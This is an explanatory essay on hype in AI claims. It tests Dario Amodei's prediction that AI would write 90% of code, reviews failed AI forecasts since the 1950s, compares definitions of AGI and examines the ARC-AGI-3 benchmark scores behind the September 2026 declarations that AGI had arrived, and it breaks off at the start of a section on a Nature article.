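# Hype and reality in claims about AGI, full autonomy and AI-driven job loss

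## What counts as hype and how a claim about AI can be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that once required human thought, such as writing a letter, programming a computer or recognising a face. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s, and it became an everyday topic of debate after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Since then, company leaders, researchers and commentators have predicted that machines will match people at most mental work within a few years and do it without supervision, that great material abundance will follow, and that a large share of today's jobs will disappear. Critics say much of this is hype.

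Both camps have been wrong often enough to justify checking their claims one at a time. Doing so requires a usable definition of hype.

### Hype, honest error, lies and advertising

Hype is a claim stated more strongly than the evidence available at the time could support, whether or not the claim later comes true. If an executive announces on a hunch that sales will double by June, the claim is hype even if sales do double. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain should expect a dry day about three times in ten, so a dry day does not turn her honest forecast into hype.

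Hype doesn't have to be a lie, because a liar knows the claim is false and many people who overstate what AI can do believe what they say. An ambition ("we aim to build this by 2030") only reports what somebody wants, so evidence can't refute it, but it becomes a forecast once the speaker adds that it will happen. Puffery is the vague praise found in advertising ("the smartest assistant ever made"), which the law mostly tolerates because no sensible buyer relies on it.

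### Models, agents and three kinds of claim

Most of the disputed claims are about language models. A language model is a program that developers train on huge amounts of text until it can plausibly continue almost any text. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and writes computer code. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on such models. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal through many steps, without needing an instruction for each one. For example, a coding agent given a bug report opens the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and prompts.

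Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a well-known one, SWE-bench, which gives a model a real open-source program and a real bug report and asks for a change that fixes the bug and passes the program's own tests. Models' scores rose from low single digits to nearly the maximum in two years. These scores depend on both the model and its harness, the set of tools it works with, so better tools can raise a score without any change to the model.

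A capability claim, such as "This system fixes nearly all the bugs in SWE-bench", is about what an AI system can do under stated conditions. A deployment claim is about what people use AI for and how much they supervise it. An impact claim is about AI's effects on jobs, profits, productivity or living standards. People constantly move from one kind of claim to the next, usually without noticing, and a good deal of hype comes from this.

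What AI models can do doesn't determine how much they are used at work, because real tasks rarely come as clear bug reports with tests attached. By mid-2026, models had nearly saturated the coding benchmark SWE-bench. That same summer, JetBrains (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide for *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* On average, agents had fully generated about 47% of the developers' work code in the previous month, as the Japanese outlet ITmedia reported in *コードの8割をAIに任せる時代に突入？*. Only about 22% of developers let agents write more than 80% of their code.

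Wide deployment doesn't prove a large impact either. Suppose a team writes 100 lines of code a day by hand. If it keeps doing so while an AI agent adds 900 lines of small conveniences that nobody would otherwise have written, AI writes 90% of the team's code but has replaced none of the human work. Real cases are less extreme but show a similar pattern. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions (self-contained blocks of code) in the programming language Python, and ran it on 80 million contributions to the code-sharing site GitHub. By December 2024, AI was writing about 30% of the functions from American contributors. When the researchers compared programmers with their own earlier output, this level of use was associated with only 2.4% more commits, the batches of changes that programmers save to a project.

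Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully reach the firms' software output or employment. With agents, the obstacle was code review, because colleagues took longer to check the new code, asked for more revisions and left more comments. Anthropic has run into the same bottleneck. Its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says that figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

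### Five questions

A claim about AI becomes testable once somebody can answer these:

1. What exactly does the speaker predict?
2. By what date?
3. With what probability?
4. Who measures it?
5. Out of what total?

The deadline alone can decide the verdict on a claim. In the spring of 2025 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said he believed AI would generate 95% of code within five years, as Jacobs recalls in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Nobody can prove that prediction wrong before 2030. At almost the same time, the head of Anthropic made a very similar prediction with a much shorter deadline, and it has probably become the most quoted test case in the debate over AI hype.

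### A worked example: 90% of the code

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave an interview in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Asked how AI would affect employment, he turned to programming, where he thought AI was progressing fastest, and said a world where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" was not far off. "I think we'll be there in three to six months", he said, adding that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it.

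The prediction was clearly due to come true between 10 June and 10 September 2025. Its content is also fairly clear, and narrower than many people remember. Amodei made a claim about deployment, and he also said that programmers would still, at least for a while, have to specify what the software should do, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure.

He did not give the other three answers. He attached no probability to the 90% forecast. The "70 or 80 percent" confidence he mentioned in that interview was for a different forecast, that within two to four years models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields. He did not say who would do the measuring. And "the code" could mean Anthropic's code, the code of the leading AI companies, or all code written anywhere. Within days, Fortune (2025) supplied a scope by reporting that AI would write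 90% of "all the code produced". Its article kept the "may" in the twelve-month forecast, but a photo caption omitted it.

The reading most favorable to the prediction is that it covers only **Anthropic's own code**, because few companies use AI more heavily. In the autumn of 2025, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic. Amodei answered that this was true on many teams, but not uniformly.

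The AI safety group Redwood Research examined this prediction about seven months after it was made, in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, drawing on public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic staff. It first limited the count to code of the kind that human employees write or might have written, measured by what the company merges into its shared codebase. This probably excludes throwaway scripts and the synthetic data that models generate for training. By that measure, Redwood estimated that AI wrote something like 50% of the code across the company and 90% on a minority of teams. Including every script that was useful even once would bring the share closer to 90%.

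Redwood also estimated the probability that Amodei had not given. If "three to six months" means a best guess of about four and a half, then he was giving roughly 65% odds of success by the sixth month, so a miss would not be surprising. Redwood's author, who had expected the prediction to fail, estimated that he had beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, meaning he had put somewhat more than twice as much probability on what happened.

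He also offered his own estimate of nine to fifteen months from the original prediction, or between December 2025 and June 2026. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged. The company considers that number conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes files that no human typed. The critic's estimate was therefore about right, though perhaps also slightly early. By September 2026, eighteen months after the interview and a year after the deadline, Claude's share had passed 90% of contributions to the codebase, according to the stock-market filing covered in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. However, Infobae noted in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) that the company did not define a "contribution",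 which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes.

Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* gives another figure, 70–90%, for code written "with Claude Code assistance", a looser test than authorship. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, put the AI-written share of his own code at 100% in January 2026, as Nolan reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (2026). All of these figures can be accurate because they are fractions of different things.

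**The leading AI companies.** Google's figures make the best series because they all measure the share of its new code that AI generates. According to Jacobs, that share was about a quarter in October 2024, half by late 2025 and 75% by April 2026. Amodei's prediction therefore missed by 40 points at Google around its deadline, and it was still unmet there a year after he made it. Most other companies' figures are hard to compare with Google's. Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* lists about ten besides Anthropic's, from 20–30% at Microsoft to 84% at the financial company Chime. Some refer to new code, some to shipped code and some to work in which AI merely helped. The companies also produce these figures themselves, and some of them sell the tools in question.

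Worldwide, AI's share of code appears to have fallen well short of the prediction. When The Information asked Claude shortly after the deadline, it gave its maker's prediction an F, estimating that AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20–25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's digest of industry surveys is weak evidence, but better evidence gives similar figures. In a survey by the software company Sonar, cited in EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. The JetBrains average for the summer of 2026 was 47%. That average counts every developer equally, so AI's share of all lines is higher if heavy users of agents produce more code than their colleagues, but it would have to be much higher for the prediction to be correct. Nobody has measured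 the worldwide share directly.

Amodei's prediction was wrong on all three readings at the deadline, unless one-off scripts count. Eighteen months after he made it, it had come true at his own company but not in the world as a whole.

Whether Amodei's prediction was hype depends on the evidence available in March 2025. AI's share of code had been about a quarter at Google a few months earlier, 30% in American open-source Python, and in the low single digits at Anthropic until it released Claude Code that February. These figures supported the direction of his prediction well, and he deserves credit for that, but they gave very little support for the September date. The date was hype, though he softened it with "I think". His later "absolutely true" is a clearer case, because he was then describing the present state of his own company and could have checked the facts. Redwood guesses that he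 had only a vague idea of the share and described it misleadingly, which would make the remark hype rather than a lie. A year later, Anthropic's own figures would have supported the same statement about the company.

### Underclaiming

Dismissals of AI can also overstate the evidence. In the autumn of 2025, someone could have concluded from Claude's F that no serious company would ever let AI write 90% of its code. About a year later, Anthropic reported that it was doing so. The claim "AI will never write real software" also does badly on the five questions. It has no deadline, it implies a probability of 100%, and the speaker can redefine "real" after each success.

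Sceptics can misjudge what a percentage is a share of, and how it was measured, as easily as enthusiasts can. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15–19% of GitHub projects showed traces of coding agents in October 2025. This is a share of projects, not of code, and many agents leave no trace, so the figure alone does not show that agents were marginal a month after Amodei's deadline. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories for commits made with Claude Code. They found 28,154 when they searched only for the agent's own account name, the usual method, and 850,157 when they also searched the messages that programmers attach to their commits. They regard even the larger count as a lower bound.

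## Does a history of failed promises discredit the present ones?

Critics often answer a new forecast about AI with an old one. Experts have been promising thinking machines for seventy years, they say, so why believe the latest date? Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, went back to the original sources to see how far this argument holds. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Since the 1950s, experts have promised machines that match human intelligence.
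2. Those promises failed.
3. Today's promises are of the same kind.
4. So today's promises will fail too.

Almost nobody disputes that the famous early promises missed their dates. It is less clear that experts in general made them. The argument that this history discredits today's promises depends mostly on the claim that today's promises are of the same kind.

### From Dartmouth to the perceptron

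The term "artificial intelligence" comes from a funding request, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, in which McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten people work together for two months at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, but they gave no date for achieving this. For the summer, they promised only "a significant advance" on at least one problem from a list that included language use, abstraction and self-improvement.

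The founders of artificial intelligence were more careful in writing than their reputation suggests, although Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* (2026) traces the field's cycle of hype and disappointment to their audacity. Even so, a Rockefeller Foundation officer was unsure there would be money for such a visionary project, according to Wikipedia's *Dartmouth workshop*. The workshop went ahead in 1956 and is best known for giving the field its name.

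The publicity around the perceptron was much wilder. A perceptron is a simple neural network, a system of connected units that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of its connections. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed it with money from the US Office of Naval Research. In July 1958 that office's Digital Computer Newsletter reported that he had "successfully demonstrated and proven" the concept of a machine that could recognise its surroundings without human training. The machine was still about a year from completion and existed only as a simulation on an IBM computer. The New York Times ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. Rosenblatt went further, claiming that it would be possible to build brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and were conscious of their existence,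 according to Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*.

He delivered a room-sized grid of 400 light sensors that sorted simple images. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple networks had certain limits, and funding for neural networks soon dwindled to almost nothing, according to a textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes.

### Four predictions, scored

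In November 1957 Herbert Simon, a future Nobel laureate in economics, told a banquet of operations researchers that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". Simon and Newell (1958) published the talk in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, with four predictions for the ten years ending in November 1967.

1. *A computer will be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it.* This took until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov over six games, so it came true 30 years late. In a survey that he completed in 1972, Lighthill (1973), in *Lighthill Report*, found the best programs playing like experienced amateurs at an English county club. Chess masters beat them easily.

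2. *A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.* Colton, in *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, judged this unmet as of 2002. Programs had proved important theorems that people had proposed, and had proposed interesting theorems that they could not prove, but no program had done both for a theorem that mathematicians considered important. The best date is May 2026, more than 58 years late, when OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* places an AI disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a famous guess about how often one distance can recur among points in a plane. People had posed the question, so a strict reader could still object that the computer didn't choose it. But they had guessed the wrong answer, and the computer found the right one.

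3. *A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value.* Nobody can give this a firm year, because Simon didn't say which critics or how many. On a loose reading it was nearly true when he said it, since a "competent judge" had told him that music by the ILLIAC computer in Illinois was aesthetically interesting.

4. *Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs.* The full wording, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein give, also allows "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". Even with that loophole it has not come true. By 1972 computer models had helped psychologists discard theories that could not be made to work, as Lighthill acknowledged, but this is a long way from most theories.

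According to Simon and Newell's *Reply* (1958), the mathematician Richard Bellman thought their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. His own letter, *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, sarcastically gives "Never make negative predictions" as a rule for would-be prophets who want to be honoured in their own time.

Bellman was right about the dates. Simon's evidence in 1957 was a handful of programs, including one that could tell a 0 from an A, one that found proofs in logic and one that played decent checkers, and he warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few". That could support the hope that computers would one day do what he predicted, but not the claim that they would do it within ten years. By the definition in the previous section, the predictions were hype, including the two that came true.

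### What experts actually promised

Simon also wrote the most quoted early forecast, that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry in an online tracker of failed predictions, dates it to his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, while Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, but the forecast failed on either date.

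Muehlhauser thinks that people exaggerate Simon's prediction, because Simon also said that humans would keep an economic advantage in work such as driving earth-moving equipment, some unscripted problem solving and face-to-face service. But this softens only his claim about impact. His claim about capability was as sweeping as it sounds, because he still said that machines would be technically capable of all of this work.

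*Life* magazine may have exaggerated the forecast it attributed to Minsky in 1970, that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would arrive in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. The reporter, Brad Darrach, also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a Stanford robot as nearly ready to roam the moon when it could barely get down a straight corridor. But Minsky did make bold forecasts, writing in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation".

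People rarely quote the less excited opinions. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. Only 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50, which meant after 2022. The survey came after the first enthusiasm had cooled, so it can't show what most researchers believed in 1960. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early papers gave no timeline. Some very prominent experts did promise human-level machines, but it is unproven that the rest did.

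### What happened to the money

Funders lost patience with the most practical promises first. In 1966 a US advisory committee reported that useful machine translation of scientific text did not exist and was not expected soon, and the government cancelled its funding for translation projects.

Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, then reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He concluded that "in no part of the field" had discoveries produced the major impact once promised. His main explanation was the combinatorial explosion: as a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine its items grows too fast for any computer to search them all. Programs worked only when their programmers built in a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject. He also reported that respected scientists were still writing to him about the prospect of an all-purpose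 machine intelligence in the 1980s. He suggested comparing past predictions with performance before believing new ones, so the argument from past failure is more than fifty years old.

The British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities, and confidence in the field took almost a decade to recover. American military funding fell at about the same time. Accounts of the period differ on how deep this first "AI winter" was, and one that Muehlhauser cites describes 1975 to 1985 as boom times, because the promise of useful applications kept total funding up.

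Expert systems were programs that applied rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. The promised benefits were commercial, and companies got them to a fair extent. Digital Equipment Corporation's system for configuring computer orders was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

In 1981 Japan announced the more ambitious Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The United States responded with a research consortium, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after the Lighthill report. Ten years later, no one had built a machine with anything like human intelligence, and AI had gone into a second winter.

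At a 1984 panel, near the height of the boom, the researcher Drew McDermott warned that expectations were too high and might end in disaster. The boom is also a poor example for the argument that past failures discredit present promises, since most of its hype concerned narrow commercial programs rather than human-level AI. Muehlhauser knows of only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992.

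### Ninety-five predicted dates

Famous quotations are a biased sample, so it helps to count predictions systematically. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The study reduced each of these to a single year, usually the midpoint if the predictor gave a range.

The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, but many put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. That was true of 21 of the 62 predictions that the study classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 it classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. One popular explanation is that a date about twenty years off makes a researcher's work look important with little risk of embarrassment before retirement. The study also tested the joke that experts predict AI will arrive just in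 time to save them from death. It found little support for this, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

The best-known finding, that experts predict no differently from anybody else, rests on a spreadsheet mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column used to identify experts actually recorded how each prediction was justified, so an expert who gave an argument could be counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on experts could be counted as an expert. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks appeared in both groups, and Darrach, the *Life* reporter, was counted as an expert.

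Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the data. People working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, put it 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions. The figure was 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everybody else. The groups are small, but the figures suggest that optimism depends a good deal on who makes the prediction. The direction of cause is unclear, because optimists are more likely to choose this work. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* lists that as one of two plausible sources of bias towards early dates, along with optimistic predictions being more likely to get published.

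### Speech recognition, always a few years away

Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, spent years predicting that speech recognition was about to become mainstream. *The AI Illusion* (Pieraccini, 2026) describes a compilation of Gates's public statements from 1997 onwards that contains six target years between 2002 and 2015. Pieraccini, a speech researcher who made similar promises in the 1990s, remembers the period with some embarrassment. Meeting those expectations took nearly thirty more years and, in his words, "a completely different technology".

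Computers did not understand ordinary speech by the early dates Gates predicted. Each missed date made it seem more reasonable to conclude that they never would, which turned out to be wrong. Lighthill had already called the large sums spent on the problem "wholly wasted" and machine reading of handwriting "completely out of reach", but phones can now understand speech and read handwriting.

### Are today's promises of the same kind?

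Missed forecasts of human-level AI don't show whether it is impossible or only late. If it arrives in 2040, every forecast that named an earlier year will have failed, just as it would have if such a machine could never exist. The failures are equally likely in both cases, so they aren't evidence for either. They do show that the forecasters were bad at judging how long it would take. The theorem prediction was 58 years overdue when the results of 2026 fulfilled it, and driverless cars missed many predicted dates before they carried paying passengers.

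A critic who predicts future failure from past failure needs to explain why the old promises failed and show that the reason still applies. The best early critics did the first of these. Muehlhauser expected the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on AI to be weak, but found it largely correct for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus and, for the most part, Lighthill were criticising programs built from hand-written rules. Today's language models are neural networks that learn from data. They descend from an approach that funders abandoned after 1969 and that has driven progress in nearly every part of AI since about 2012, as Obsolete recounts. Today's systems have limits too, but critics have to show what those are rather than assume that the criticisms from 1965 still apply.

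The evidence is also far stronger than it was. Simon extrapolated from a handful of demonstrations, whereas a forecaster in 2026 has years of test scores and deployment figures. Many current promises are due in a few years instead of twenty. The shorter deadlines let people catch errors sooner, though they don't make the promises more likely to come true. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts judge best when they get quick feedback. Amodei got feedback within six months, which was impossible for someone predicting AI for 1985.

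Present forecasts have one weakness that is almost unchanged from past ones. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by grind, which needs only more work and money, from progress by insight, which needs ideas that nobody has had yet. People forecast grind fairly well but insight badly. A forecast that extends the trend in computing power or test scores assumes that the remaining progress is all grind, often without showing that it is.

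Many early researchers also mistakenly believed that a program able to play chess brilliantly would have captured the core of human thought. Deep Blue beat the world champion but could do nothing except play chess. Today's models are far more general, but settling an old conjecture still doesn't show that a model can run a payroll department.

The record of failed promises justifies heavily discounting predicted dates, especially when the person giving them works on the thing promised. It doesn't justify equal confidence that the present promises will fail. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) concluded from a set of case studies that all types of AI prediction need more uncertainty, which applies to predictions of failure too.

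## Artificial general intelligence: the definitions and the claim that it has arrived

In September 2026, after many missed forecasts of AGI, two prominent figures in the AI industry suggested that it was already here. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought historians might date its arrival to his company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared for the second time that year that it had arrived, which TechSpot reported under the headline *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

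People use "AGI" to mean at least half a dozen different things, which makes the claim that it has arrived hard to check, even though a claim about the present should be easier to check than a forecast.

### The rival definitions

The term "AGI" began as a label used by a small group of researchers who still wanted to build thinking machines during the AI winter of the 1990s, according to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. One of them, Ben Goertzel, recalls that people thought anyone with such plans was "a nutcase".

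In a widely cited 2007 definition, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter described intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version adds up the agent's expected performance in every environment that a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones. Nobody can calculate this sum. It also has no threshold for AGI, so it could be used to rank two machines but not to decide whether either was an AGI.

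OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is much more commercial. A machine could converse brilliantly and still not qualify, because it would have to do most paid work better than people and largely on its own.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "artificial general intelligence" to mean a system that can do nearly any cognitive task people can do, including tasks nobody is paid for.

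Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to make this kind of definition measurable. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, as worded in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). They borrowed a theory from human intelligence testing that divides the mind into broad abilities, such as general knowledge and memory, and those into narrower ones. A system gets a score from 0 to 100%, and only 100% means AGI. They scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at just under 60%, and identified long-term memory as the most serious gap.

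François Chollet objects to scoring skills at all. He argues that a developer can give a system almost any skill with enough training data, so a high score needn't show intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he co-founded, therefore defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, rejects the term "artificial general intelligence". He thinks human intelligence is specialised, so calling a human-level machine "general" is a mistake.

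### When the definition was worth money

For several years, a large contract between Microsoft and OpenAI depended on the meaning of AGI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, under terms that would end its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through its revisions.

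The charter's wording is too vague for a contract, and in 2023 the companies reportedly agreed on a more precise definition. According to documents described by The Information in December 2024, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Because this test depends on profit rather than the range of tasks a system can do, it would have excluded a very capable system that couldn't earn that much and might have included a narrow one that could.

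In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first (Microsoft, 2025).

They dropped this arrangement six months later. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, its payments, subject to a total cap, run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft holds a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both concluded that the AGI clause was dead. So by September Brockman could call a model AGI without Microsoft losing its licence.

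### The September declarations

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Brockman said that when people look back in a couple of years and ask when AGI was created, the answer will be around now, and "I think it might be about this model", as quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. This is a hedged guess about what people will later agree on, and he didn't tie it to any definition of AGI, including the one in OpenAI's charter.

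Huang's first declaration, in March, at least used a definition, which came from the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman asked when an AI could do Huang's job, which he described as starting, growing and running a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think it's now", Huang answered. "I think we've achieved AGI." He then pointed out that Fridman had said a billion and hadn't said forever, as Jacobs reported in *“We've achieved AGI,” says Nvidia CEO* (2026).

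Huang had in mind something like a digital influencer or a virtual-pet app that became "out of the blue an instant success", according to Financial Express' *NVIDIA boss Jensen Huang proclaims humans have already ‘achieved AGI’*. He added that many such products fade after a couple of months and that the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia were zero. Those concessions leave little more than the claim that an AI could get lucky once with an app, for which he gave a conjecture but no example.

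### What ARC-AGI-3 tests

The best evidence behind the September excitement was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's third benchmark. It consists of small puzzle games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out what the keys do and how to win. They contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so knowledge of the world hardly helps. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 25 public games for demonstration and 110 private ones, half of which the foundation uses to test commercial models.

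Scores depend on how few moves the player needs. For each level, the scorer divides the number of moves in a human baseline by the number the AI took, then squares the result. If people need 10 moves and the AI needs 20, the AI gets 25% for that level. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones, and an unfinished level earns nothing. Random button-pressing therefore scores close to zero even if it sometimes completes a level.

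The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person scores well below 100%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified if at least two of them finished every level. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of moves among only the people who completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set.

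When the test came out in March 2026, the best commercial model scored 0.5%. In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% in September. At its maximum effort setting, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The organisers had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, and they admit that this didn't happen. By November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 97.72%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

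Efficiency can also be measured in money and data, not just moves. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than a person after reading far less, instead of having to read the whole internet first.

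### 99.9% or 62.7%

Astra scored 99.9% with one harness and 62.7% with another. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* presents this difference as the main news of the launch.

The foundation originally refused to use any special harness for official scores, with good reason. Before the launch, it had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested them on games the researchers hadn't seen. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The gain came from the human designers' ingenuity, which didn't transfer to the second game.

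OpenAI complained in July about a different problem, that the official setup discarded a model's private reasoning after every move. The model had to work out the game again each time from only its past moves and some brief notes. The setup also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarises old material instead of deleting it. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

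ARC Prize defended a common setup without provider-specific settings as the fair way to compare models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize has since decided to publish results from two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

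The case for the Standard harness is that it tests every company's model under the same conditions, and that a real AGI should cope with those conditions, just as a person who had to rely on written notes would learn to write good ones. It is also the right harness for measuring progress. Scores on it rose dramatically, from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra. Astra's 99.9% is not comparable with Sol's 7.8% because it comes from a different test.

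The argument for using the Provider Adapter is that the human testers could remember their own thoughts. A fair test of a chess player wouldn't wipe her memory after each move and leave her with a notepad. The settings are also general ones that paying customers use, and they contain no advice about puzzle games, so the foundation's old objection to handcrafted harnesses doesn't apply. The 99.9% score is the fairer measure of what Astra can do. Even 62.7% probably beats the average tester, since OpenAI's 48% estimate for testers comes from the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

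An early draft of OpenAI's announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6%, but the live site gave 99.9%. Some critics suspected OpenAI of choosing a flattering score, and two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, blamed "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning a test under slightly different conditions to find the highest score. ARC Prize's table lists both figures as results for different effort settings. OpenAI evidently did switch to the better one, but this made little difference because Astra scored at least 96.7% at all six settings. The researchers have a stronger complaint about Astra's hallucination rate, meaning how often it makes things up. OpenAI cut the published rate from 4.2% to 2.0% after the launch, then changed it back to 4.2%.

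A developer could also prepare a model by training it on thousands of imitation games. The foundation believes something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its first two benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for those puzzles in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the code. The foundation therefore made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 very different from the public ones, which makes this shortcut harder but not impossible.

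Even a perfect score on the benchmark would not prove AGI. ARC Prize said so from the start and repeated it about Astra: "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Every game has fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike most of life. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that matching human efficiency doesn't show that a model formed the same abstractions as a person. The result does refute the popular claim that language models can only repeat what they have seen and must fail at anything new.

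### The argument in Nature

Seven months before Astra, four academics had already argued in Nature that AGI was here. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks rested their case on models that look weak by the standards of late 2026. Johnson, writing for the University of California, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* set out their reasoning, which comes down to this:

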